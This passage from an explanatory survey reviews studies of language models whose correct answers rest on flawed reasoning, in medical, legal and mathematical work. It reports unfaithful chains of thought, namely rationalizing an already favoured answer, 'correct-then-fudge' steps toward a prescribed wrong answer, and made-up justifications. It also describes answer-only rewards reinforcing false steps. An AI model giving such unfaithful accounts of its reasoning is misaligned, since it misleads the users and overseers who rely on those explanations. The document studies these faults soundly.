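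Singh and Chandrasekhar also asked GPT-5 for one supporting reference per answer. In 7 of the 44 right answers (15.9 percent), the reference could not be found or did not support the claim. The rate among wrong answers was 50 percent. A false statement about what a guideline recommends is a false premise, even if the rest of the medical argument is correct. Between 16 and 20 percent of the right answers had at least one of the two kinds of fault, depending on how many had both.

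Progress in the models probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 35.5 and 4.5 percent. GPT-4V had to describe an image every time, and most of its flaws were in those descriptions, whereas many of the orthopaedic questions had no image. GPT-5 also wrote only a brief rationale, which leaves less room for error. Its rationales were graded on agreement with an official explanation, while GPT-4V's were graded on correctness in each of three parts.

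Another medical study found far more faulty reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons*, Verma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check the reasoning of language models that screen for rheumatoid arthritis. The best model identified the disease correctly about 95 percent of the time, but the clinicians judged nearly 68 percent of its reasoning incorrect. If both figures cover the same patients, at least 63 percent of cases combined a right prediction with incorrect reasoning. Screening has few possible outcomes, so it is easier for a model to be right for a bad reason than on a quiz with five options.

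An explanation of a multiple-choice answer should also give good reasons for rejecting the other options. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, checked this on 108 questions from Spain's medical residency exam. Four open models gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. The grader was another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which compared those reasons with commentaries that physicians had published. By its labels, the share of right answers that rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason was

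- 38 percent for Qwen3-8B,
- 19 percent for Qwen3-14B,
- 15 percent for MedGemma-27B, and
- 13 percent for Gemma-3-27B.

One question asks for the most plausible cause of newly clubbed fingers in an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis because it supposedly does not usually cause clubbing. Pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The physician rejected it because it would not cause clubbing so suddenly.

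No physician checked the grader's labels, and some are clearly wrong. On a question about diabetic kidney disease, one option was that a high level of protein in the urine is unlikely. Three of the models rejected it because a high level is likely, which is also the physician's reason, but the grader marked all three as wrong. Such errors inflate the rates. The rates per answer are also higher than the rates per reason, because a single bad reason counts against the whole answer. The grader marked 11 to 21 percent of all the reasons for rejecting options as wrong, depending on the model.

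A favorable grade can also mislead if the rubric measures something other than soundness. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 models on difficult blood-cancer cases, and checked 50 of the grades themselves. In total, 91.1 percent of the traces reached the threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, and only 8.8 percent contained an identified error. Yet average accuracy across the 32 models in the study was 56.3 percent. The rubric gives points for summarizing the case, listing possible diagnoses, linking findings to them and considering alternatives, and a trace can do all of these and still reach a wrong diagnosis. The list of reasoning errors also excluded both incorrect diagnoses and missed key findings, which the study measured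 in other ways.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends low reasoning scores for right answers with materially invalid or incomplete reasoning. Comparing explanations that reach the same answer is another way to keep the answer from influencing the grade. *MedGuideX* (2026) selected 30 cases in which GPT-5 and a small model trained on clinical guidelines had both given the right diagnosis. Two practicing physicians compared the explanations without knowing which model had written them, and the results favored the small model. This kind of comparison shows which explanation is better but not whether either is sound.

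### Legal explanations

In law, even experts can disagree about the right answer, and the quality of the reasoning matters in its own right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court found a violation. Under its four-step test, the court considers whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

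Three senior law students with training in the court's case law graded 60 assessments of 22 cases. They scored each of the four steps in an assessment from 1 to 5 for how comprehensive it was compared with the court's own assessment, or 0 if it was missing. The average score was 3.95 when the prompt did not describe the steps and 4.45 when it included an expert's description of them. Predictions did not improve along with the explanations. Accuracy was 82 percent without the description and 77 percent with it, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77 percent of the time.

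Across the 60 assessments, the average score was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between score and correctness was only 0.08. This is evidence against using accuracy as a substitute for grading the reasoning. It is not strong evidence that accuracy and reasoning quality are unrelated, because most scores were close together at the top of the scale and most predictions matched the more common outcome.

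The students' scores measured comprehensiveness, but a closer reading also revealed problems of soundness. One case, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Under the court's test, that finding would have been enough for a violation, but the model went on to the later steps without concluding that the interference was unlawful or predicting a violation on that ground. The court accepted that the interference was lawful, partly because neither side disputed its lawfulness, which could not be inferred from the facts the model received.

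*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) allows a more direct count of right answers with flawed reasons, though for older models. Human evaluators checked 30 reasoning chains from each of four models and reported the shares with right answers and with fully correct reasoning. The table converts those shares into numbers of chains, assuming that every fully correct chain also had the right answer.

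| Model | Right answers | Fully correct chains | Right answers with a flawed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 18 | 15 | 3 (17 percent) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 | 8 | 5 (38 percent) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10 | 7 | 3 (30 percent) |
| Mistral-7B-v2-Instruct | 8 | 4 | 4 (50 percent) |

With so few right answers per model, the percentages are rough, but none of the four models was free of the problem.

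Other expert evaluations in law do not count such cases. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers graded answers to 87 bar exam questions from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. They gave separate scores out of 10 for the facts, the cited articles of law and the analysis. This resembles REVEAL's separation of facts from logic, since the first two scores mostly concern premises and the third concerns the inferences drawn from them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 had the highest overall scores, 7.55 and 7.52, but these averages do not show how many answers contained a faulty step.

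In *PROSLEX* (2026), a study of Indian law, experts rated how well each explanation matched the statute that the model had predicted. GPT-4 averaged 3.91 out of 4 and DeepSeek 3.83. These scores are weak evidence of soundness, because an explanation can closely match the predicted statute even if the model predicted the wrong one.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics has a clearer standard than medicine or law, because a proof with a serious gap does not establish its result. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. Their instructions defined which omissions were acceptable, so that they would not fail a proof for skipping a routine detail.

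For one group of problems with a final answer, Dekoninck and colleagues kept only solutions that got it right, and the judges then decided whether each proof was valid. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8 percent of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30 percent. A ranking by final answers would not show this difference. The rate of right answers with flawed reasons can therefore vary greatly between models of the same generation, even on the same problems and under the same grading standard.

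### How much graders agree

All these rates depend on human judgments, and graders often disagree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In RDTE, for example, two annotators disagreed on 21 percent of the steps. If chance would produce disagreement on 45 percent, alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.45, or about 0.53, which is the value Weir and colleagues report. Cohen's kappa similarly corrects for chance agreement between two graders.

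The table also includes *MedPRMBench* (2026), for which physicians in China marked the wrong steps in medical reasoning chains that had been deliberately corrupted.

| What people graded | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| REVEAL, factual steps | not reported | α = 0.49 |
| REVEAL, logical steps | not reported | α = 0.46 |
| RDTE | 79 percent | α = 0.53 |
| Steps by Entailer (Tafjord and colleagues) | 70 percent | α = 0.34 |
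| Steps by GPT-3 (Clark and colleagues, 2023) | 61 percent | α = 0.31 |
| *MedPRMBench*, wrong steps | 84.7 percent | κ = 0.69 |
| GPT-4V's image descriptions | not reported | κ = 0.47 |
| GPT-4V's recalled knowledge | not reported | κ = 0.56 |
| GPT-4V's reasoning | not reported | κ = 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4's legal steps | 87 percent within one point | α = 0.09 |
| Competition proofs | 90.4 percent | not reported |

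Nearly all the law students' scores for the legal steps were 4 or 5, so they would have been within a point of one another most of the time by chance. The very low alpha therefore doesn't mean that the students had wildly different opinions, but it does mean that the small differences between their scores carry little information. This is another reason for caution about the correlation of 0.08.

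Detailed instructions probably explain much of RDTE's advantage over the two earlier datasets, by Tafjord and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues. Graders for those datasets had only general instructions to judge whether the reasoning went wrong. They passed most of the steps, but Weir and colleagues inspected the steps and found many with redundant, irrelevant or fallacious arguments. Different models wrote the steps in each dataset, so the pass rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the drop from most steps passing to 27 percent in RDTE suggests that the instructions can affect the pass rate as much as the model does, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the grading standard.

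Dropping the disputed cases also affects the results. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 224 chains, 18 percent of the total, because each had at least one step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label. The published rates cover only the other 1,002. The logical error rate was 18.5 percent for those chains, but for all chains it would be 15 percent if none of the 224 had a logical error and 33 percent if all of them did. Among the disputed logical steps, the most common difficulties were calculations or units, unclear references, and an invalid inference in an earlier step. Propagated errors therefore still made labeling difficult, despite the rule meant to exclude them.

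Ordinary grading mistakes matter most when flaws are rare. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4 percent agreement that each judge is wrong about 5 percent of the time. Suppose that judges are equally likely to fail a valid proof and to pass an invalid one. If e is the true share of flawed proofs and p is the judges' error rate, the measured share is

m = e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p, which gives e = (m − p)/(1 − 2p).

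With p = 0.05, a measured share of 8 percent, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, corresponds to a true share of about 3 percent. A measured share of 30 percent, close to o3's, falls only to about 28 percent. More than half of the flaws found in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs could therefore be grading mistakes.

But the assumption of equal errors is doubtful. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the true rates may be higher than the measured ones. Jin and colleagues found that, across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Each specialty had different questions and only one physician, so differences between the specialties could explain part of the pattern. But if the pattern reflects the physicians' skill, less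 knowledgeable graders miss flaws. Missed flaws matter most for low rates that depend on one person's judgment, such as the 4.5 percent for GPT-5.

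## Experiments on how unsupported steps arise

Graders' counts of unsupported steps do not show what causes them, so researchers test a possible cause by changing one condition, such as whether the answer comes before or after the explanation, and comparing the results.

The most basic candidate is the way developers train language models. A model first learns to predict text. For an input x and a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the probability the model gives the text is

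p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the texts in the training data. This probability is a product of factors, each of which is the probability of the next token given the preceding ones, and the formula has no term for truth or entailment. A step that people often write in a given position therefore gets a high probability whether or not it is valid.

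Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is enough to produce false statements wherever a model cannot distinguish facts from plausible errors. They add that most tests then reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

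Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many chains and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) models each step in a chain of T steps with reward r as in effect receiving r/T, whether or not the step is correct. In an eight-step chain with a reward of 1, a false step gets the same 1/8 as the others. Across many chains, training does select against errors that usually lead to wrong answers, because they appear mostly in chains that receive no reward, but it does not select against errors that leave the answer unchanged.

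*ContextRL* (2026) gives an example of such an error in a question about two pairs of magnets. The model chose the right option but claimed that the first pair attract each other, although the picture shows two south poles facing each other. A reward for the final answer would have reinforced the false claim.

Running a computer program reveals the true value at every step, so errors in a model's predictions of those values can be counted. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) reports that CodeReasoner-7B, a model rewarded only for the final result, predicted 85.6 percent of programs' outputs correctly but only 63.5 percent of the intermediate values. Even if every intermediate value was wrong when the output was wrong, about a quarter must also have been wrong when the output was right, assuming that both groups had similar numbers of values per program. A model whose training also covered the intermediate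 steps scored 91.6 and 80.7 percent, which gives about 12 percent by the same calculation. The two systems were developed separately, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### Valid steps in invented worlds

Another possible cause is that models cannot draw inferences at all and only repeat what they memorized in training. This is hard to test with ordinary questions, because a model may have learned the conclusion in training. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, therefore built PrOntoQA, a set of questions about small, program-generated worlds.

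In a "true" world, a problem might give the premises that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, followed by the question of whether Fae is not herbivorous. A "false" world uses real words in statements that are mostly false, such as "All mammals are cats". A "fictional" world uses invented words such as "wumpus", so the model can't rely on facts learned in training. Every proof repeatedly applies the rule that if all Fs are Gs and something is an F, it is a G. The sentences are so simple that a program can translate each of the model's steps back into logic and check whether it follows from the earlier ones.

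Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 on 400 questions per condition, and only the strongest, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On fictional questions that needed five steps, 93.2 percent of its steps were valid by the rule shown in its examples, 2.4 percent were valid by another rule, and 5.9 percent were invalid (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent). But its accuracy on five-step questions fell to chance when the facts appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed.

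In the failed proofs, the first departure from the correct path was usually a valid but unhelpful step. For example, the model might conclude from "Fae is a carnivore" that Fae is a mammal, which follows from the text but does not help to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. The longer the model stayed off the path, the less likely it was to return, and in one example it eventually made an invalid step. Some invalid steps may therefore result from poor planning rather than an inability to apply the rule.

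Accuracy was much higher in true worlds and did not fall when the number of steps rose from three to five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps. But an explanation with skipped steps shows less of how the conclusion follows from the premises in the text.

### Explaining before or after answering

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested whether the order of answer and explanation matters. Some of the questions were synthetic. For example, a short text states that Mary hangs out with Danielle, that Danielle is a student, and that Christopher agrees with Kevin, who is also a student. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the answer is Mary. A good explanation repeats the two sentences that establish this.

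A program checked whether each explanation was factual, meaning that its sentences appeared in the text, and whether it supported the model's answer. Ye and Durrett also used an adversarial version of HotpotQA, which has questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, along with added misleading paragraphs. They judged the HotpotQA explanations by hand. The table gives percentages of the 250 questions in each set.

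| Questions and model | Order | Right answers | Factual explanations | Explanations that support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, InstructGPT | Answer first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| Synthetic, InstructGPT | Explanation first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 |
| Synthetic, text-davinci-002 | Answer first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |
| Synthetic, text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
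| HotpotQA, InstructGPT | Answer first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| HotpotQA, InstructGPT | Explanation first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 |

When the answer comes first, the explanation can no longer change it. On the synthetic questions, the text supports only one answer, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer must misstate the text. To support "Christopher", for instance, the model would have to claim that Christopher hangs out with Kevin. InstructGPT gave the right answer 54.8 percent of the time, and 4.8 percent of its explanations failed to support the answer, so at most 59.6 percent of its explanations could have been factual.

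When the model writes the explanation first, it does not yet have an answer to justify. It can copy two true sentences from the text, but they may be irrelevant to the question or may not support the answer it then gives. On the synthetic questions, this order produced fewer ungrounded claims but more answers that did not follow from the explanation. GPT-3 and OPT, the other two models that Ye and Durrett tested, showed the same trade-off. On HotpotQA, however, both measures improved when the explanation came first.

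In some conditions, the factuality of an explanation was a good predictor of whether the answer was correct. When InstructGPT answered synthetic questions before explaining, factuality matched correctness in 89.6 percent of cases. When it explained first, the match fell to 66.5 percent, because a factual explanation could still precede a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, the match was about 80 percent in either order.

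On the synthetic questions, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and chose the first with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4 to 74.8 percent. This method requires a text to check the explanations against. They did not score factuality on e-SNLI because its explanations often rely on common knowledge that the input neither supports nor contradicts.

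### Errors that snowball

A model that answers too early may go on to state things it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether certain numbers are prime, whether any U.S. senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models began their replies to these questions, 500 of each kind, with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time.

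Zhang and colleagues argue that a model cannot work out answers like these in the single round of computation before its first word. Theoretical results support this for large enough primes and flight networks, under standard assumptions about how hard the problems are. The early answer then stays in the text, and the most likely continuation is a justification of it.

GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues took false claims like this one from ChatGPT's and GPT-4's explanations and asked the same model about each claim in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent, which suggests that most of these errors were not due to a lack of knowledge. But every claim in this test was false, so any tendency to answer "no" would have raised both figures.

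Asking for steps before the answer reduced the error rate to zero for questions about senators, at most 10 percent for primes and at most 30 percent for flights. About 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could identify as false when asked about it separately, so snowballing can also begin within the steps. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then built its route on the invented one.

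These numbers depend heavily on the experiment's design. The correct answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to all the others. GPT-4 was right only 16.6 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so it must have tended strongly toward the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions they expected the models to get wrong.

Artificial tasks can show that a cause produces unsupported steps under certain conditions, but not how much it contributes to them in ordinary explanations. In PrOntoQA and in Ye and Durrett's synthetic questions, the text states every necessary premise. Ordinary questions often depend on background knowledge, and people can disagree about whether a missing premise matters. Error rates measured on artificial tasks therefore cannot be applied to medical questions, for example.

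### Reasons for an answer already favored

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that the wording of a prompt can bias a model's answer without the explanation revealing the source of the bias. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) summarized that result and looked for similar behavior on plainly worded questions with no deliberate bias. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. The right answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other.

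One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time explaining that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Answering no to both questions is contradictory, so at least one of the explanations must be unsound.

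Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a wider tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type. By this standard, 13.5 percent of pairs qualified for GPT-4o-mini, but only two pairs, or 0.04 percent, qualified for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of written thinking. The effect therefore also occurs with natural questions, but it was uncommon in most of these models.

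It is less certain that the favored answer causes the reasoning. In about half of the affected pairs, the model changed a fact between the two questions, such as a film's release date, but otherwise kept the same argument. The wording of the question might have affected which date it recalled. But in a median of 18 percent of affected pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity partly encoded the bias before the written reasoning began. They consider this good evidence for rationalization but not proof.

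Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained only to predict text, had a rate of 3.25 percent, compared with 2.09 percent for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had further training. The effect therefore does not come only from training models to please people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its thinking limit was 64,000 tokens rather than 1,024. With the higher limit, it gave made-up reasons for a yes or no answer to some questions that it had declined to answer, for lack of information, with the lower limit.

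The same paper describes correct answers with unjustified steps. One problem from the Putnam mathematics competition asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, gave the correct answer, n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one combination, which failed. It then stated that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward, without showing any such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

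Arcuschin and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained to think at length from each of three developers. In all three pairs, the thinking version used these shortcuts in a smaller share of its correct answers. Because the thinking versions were the ones trained with final-answer rewards, this is evidence that such rewards do not cause most unsupported steps. But the versions also differ in other ways, such as how much they write before answering, and the rewards still do not require correct steps.

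### Supplying the answer in advance

A more direct test of rationalization is to tell the model which answer to reach. If that answer is wrong, no sound explanation for it exists, so researchers can see where the model's explanation goes wrong.

In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to simulate students. They gave it math word problems, each with a student's wrong answer. They told it to write as a confident seventh-grader who makes one plausible mistake, and to report that the answer was unreachable if no such mistake would produce it.

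In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The model wrote x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. The prescribed answer was 4, so it added that the package size was 10 − 6 = 4 because Julia had used 3 of her original spoons. Nothing in the problem gives a 6. In another problem, the model correctly calculated 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18, wrote that this was not right, and replaced it with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. The second expression is the same calculation in a different order and also equals 18.

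Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged 26,584 explanations and gave 23.8 percent the lowest realism score, which is reserved mainly for this fault and for incoherent arithmetic. The percentage does not separate the two. The judge also missed some cases, including an explanation that correctly found that a driver must average 90 miles per hour, then switched to the prescribed 60 because the driver had already been going at that speed.

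The experiment shows that a model can insert an unsupported step when instructed to reach a false answer, but not how often this happens without such an instruction. The prompt also contained the correct answer, so the correct working in these explanations does not prove that the model solved the problems unaided.

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write bad steps because they are unsure of the answer. If so, giving them the correct answer should help. They ran four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with and without the answer.

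In one part of the experiment, the models had to find faulty steps in existing reasoning chains. Knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the improvement in the remaining one was tiny. In the other part, the models wrote their own chains for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and the chains were scored with a set of automatic measures. Only CosmosQA, a set of reading comprehension questions, showed an improvement for all four models, and it was small. On grade-school math, o4-mini's score for agreement with the source was 0.82 with the answer and 0.83 without it.

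Ling and colleagues conclude that the faults come from the structure of the reasoning rather than from uncertainty about the answer. The experiment does not fully support this, because finding an error in someone else's chain is a different task from writing a sound one. The written chains were scored on agreement with the source, informativeness and grammar, none of which directly measures whether each step follows. The results do suggest that telling a model the right answer may not be enough to fix its reasoning.

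### Continuing from a corrupted step

If early errors snowball, inserting an error into a model's chain of thought should lead it to a wrong answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models trained to reason at length. They cut each model's own correct chain at one of five points, altered the text there and had the model continue from that point eight times. Some alterations were meant to introduce an incorrect step or a false mathematical fact.

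In one problem, the model must find a two-digit number such that writing a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model generated "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the condition in the problem. Most models recovered in nearly all cases, where recovery means that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The two strongest models recovered in more than 99 percent of cases even after five incorrect steps in a row.

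Expressions of doubt seem to contribute to recovery. They normally appeared in about 15 percent of sentences and became much more common right after most alterations. Having another model paraphrase the chain so far removed many of them. Doubt then appeared in only about 8 percent of the sentences that followed, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrase was supposed to preserve the content, so changing the style without adding errors could harm accuracy more than inserting a false step.

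The test is easier than it appears, because every model had already solved every problem and von Recum and colleagues checked only the final answers. A chain could therefore count as a recovery even if it never corrected the false step. Some of the inserted errors may also have been harmless. The paper's example of an incorrect step for the two-digit problem is that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number, which is exactly the condition given in the problem.

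An inserted error does more damage when the model has no chance to correct it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at one sentence, well before the end. The jump came after 43 to 68 percent of the chain in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after only 13 to 23 percent in a Gemma 4 model.

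Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the jump and forced an answer at that point, the model still gave its original answer in 61 percent of cases. When they made the same change to the part after the jump, it did so in 95 percent. Some of the difference arose because the model could still read the intact earlier part in the second case. The researchers had kept only chains in which writing out the steps made the model more confident, so these figures do not apply to every chain.

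Later steps often look like careful checking but seldom affect the answer, so training that rewards only the answer would do little to remove errors in them. Not every chain that leaves the model's initial answer unchanged is a rationalization, however. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same with and without a chain mostly when the model had a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful chains were more common when that belief was weak.

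### Training on flawed chains

Developers often train smaller models on reasoning chains that larger models wrote, keeping only the chains with the right final answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) manually examined ten such chains from each of two models. Four of the ten from Google's Gemma-2-27B and two of the ten from a Qwen model were fundamentally flawed.

In one example, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one math course. There are nine ways to do this: three with both math courses, three with only Algebra and three with only Geometry. The reasoning chain counted the three combinations with both math courses three times and reached nine by luck. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this chain as training material.

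More than half of the discarded wrong-answer chains that the researchers examined had only minor problems. To test whether such chains were useful, Chandra and colleagues trained small models on human solutions, model-written chains with right answers, or model-written chains with wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29 percent after training on human solutions, 38 percent after right-answer chains and 40 percent after wrong-answer chains. Right answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of arithmetic operations, where the same model scored 36 percent after training on right-answer chains and 16 percent after wrong-answer chains.

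The researchers attribute the GSM8K result partly to style, because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. On a harder set of math problems, training Gemma-2-2B on human solutions paraphrased by Gemma-2-27B, rather than on the originals, raised its score from 17 to 20 percent. They also attribute the result to the many correct steps in chains that end in wrong answers.

To test how much correct steps matter, researchers asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed reasoning chains, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with chains that reached the right answer. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's scores on the harder problems after training on each mixture.

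| Share of completely flawed chains | Right answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23 |
| 25 percent | 18 |
| 50 percent | 14 |
| 75 percent | 12 |
| 100 percent | 8 |

When a quarter of the chains were flawed, the model still did about as well as after training on human solutions. Training only on flawed chains lowered its score below the 12 percent it had before this training. A large share of flawed reasoning therefore lowers accuracy, but developers who look only at accuracy can miss a moderate share. Chandra and colleagues likewise scored the trained models on their final answers, not their steps, so the results do not show whether a model trained on the course-counting chain also learns to double-count.

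## Systems that filter each step as they build an explanation

Checking only the final answer lets flawed reasoning through, so some systems check each step before adding it to the explanation. They generate several candidate steps and pass them to a verifier, which is any program or model that judges whether a step or an explanation is acceptable. They discard the steps it rejects and build the explanation from the rest.

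Most of these systems build entailment trees like those in EntailmentBank, where each statement should follow from the statements directly below it. Dalvi and colleagues released the dataset in 2021 with trees for 1,840 school science questions. Annotators spent about 20 minutes on each question, and the average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps.

The dataset has three tasks of increasing difficulty. In each, the model must produce a tree for a given hypothesis. The tree counts as perfect only if its facts, structure and intermediate conclusions all match those of the human-written reference tree.

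| Task | What the model receives besides the question, answer and hypothesis | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the facts in the reference tree | 35.3 percent |
| 2 | The same facts mixed with 15 to 20 others | 25.6 percent |
| 3 | A large collection of science facts | 2.9 percent |

These scores are for EntailmentWriter, a model that writes the whole tree in one pass. In the third task, a search program first selected 25 facts for it, which on average included only 66 percent of the necessary ones.

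EntailmentWriter sometimes chose the right facts but combined them badly. In one example, the correct answer was that a person cannot see someone in a dark room. From the facts that one person is in a dark room and another is looking into it, the model generated the conclusion that the person outside can see the person inside. This contradicts the answer the tree was supposed to support, and a check on that step could have caught the error.

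### Why matching a reference tree does not measure validity

Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest task by hand and found 58 percent fully correct, compared with about 35 percent by the automatic score. The two results usually differed because a tree can have several valid structures. For example, the reference may draw its conclusion from three facts at once, while the model combines two of them first and then adds the third. The model's steps then earn no credit.

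Matching can also be too lenient. The scoring program accepts an intermediate conclusion if it scores high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to the one in the reference. In a check against 300 hand-scored examples, the measure had a specificity of 0.80, so it accepted about a fifth of the sentences that people had marked as wrong.

EntailmentBank also contains only correct answers, so a model can do well on it without having to reject a false hypothesis. A system that chooses between answers needs to recognize bad explanations for the wrong answers.

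### How Entailer builds a proof

Entailer, the 2022 system that answered the belt-buckle question, uses one language model with 11 billion parameters for three jobs. It writes premises that might entail a hypothesis, scores whether a statement is true, and scores whether a step is valid regardless of whether its premises are true. Both scores range from 0 to 1. Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on EntailmentBank and on the labeled arguments for wrong answers, such as the one about the six-legged rabbit.

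For a multiple-choice question, Entailer works as follows:

1. Turn each answer option into a hypothesis, such as "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow".
2. Generate sets of premises that might entail the hypothesis. The best configuration generates six sets for the answer itself and one for each premise further down.
3. Score each premise and the step. Discard the set if any score is below 0.5.
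4. Multiply the scores and keep the set with the highest product.
5. Treat each premise as a new hypothesis and try to prove it in the same way, up to a depth of three. Keep the new proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct belief in the premise.
6. Choose the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

The score of a proof with premises p₁ to pₙ is

proof score = s(p₁) × … × s(pₙ) × e,

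where e is the score for the step and s(p) is either the model's direct belief in a premise or the score of its proof, whichever is higher.

Tafjord and colleagues illustrate the scores with the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal. The premises are that a paperclip is made of steel, which scores 0.995, and that steel is a metal. The step scores 0.998. The paper gives no score for the second premise, but if it were 0.99, the proof score would be

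0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998 ≈ 0.983.

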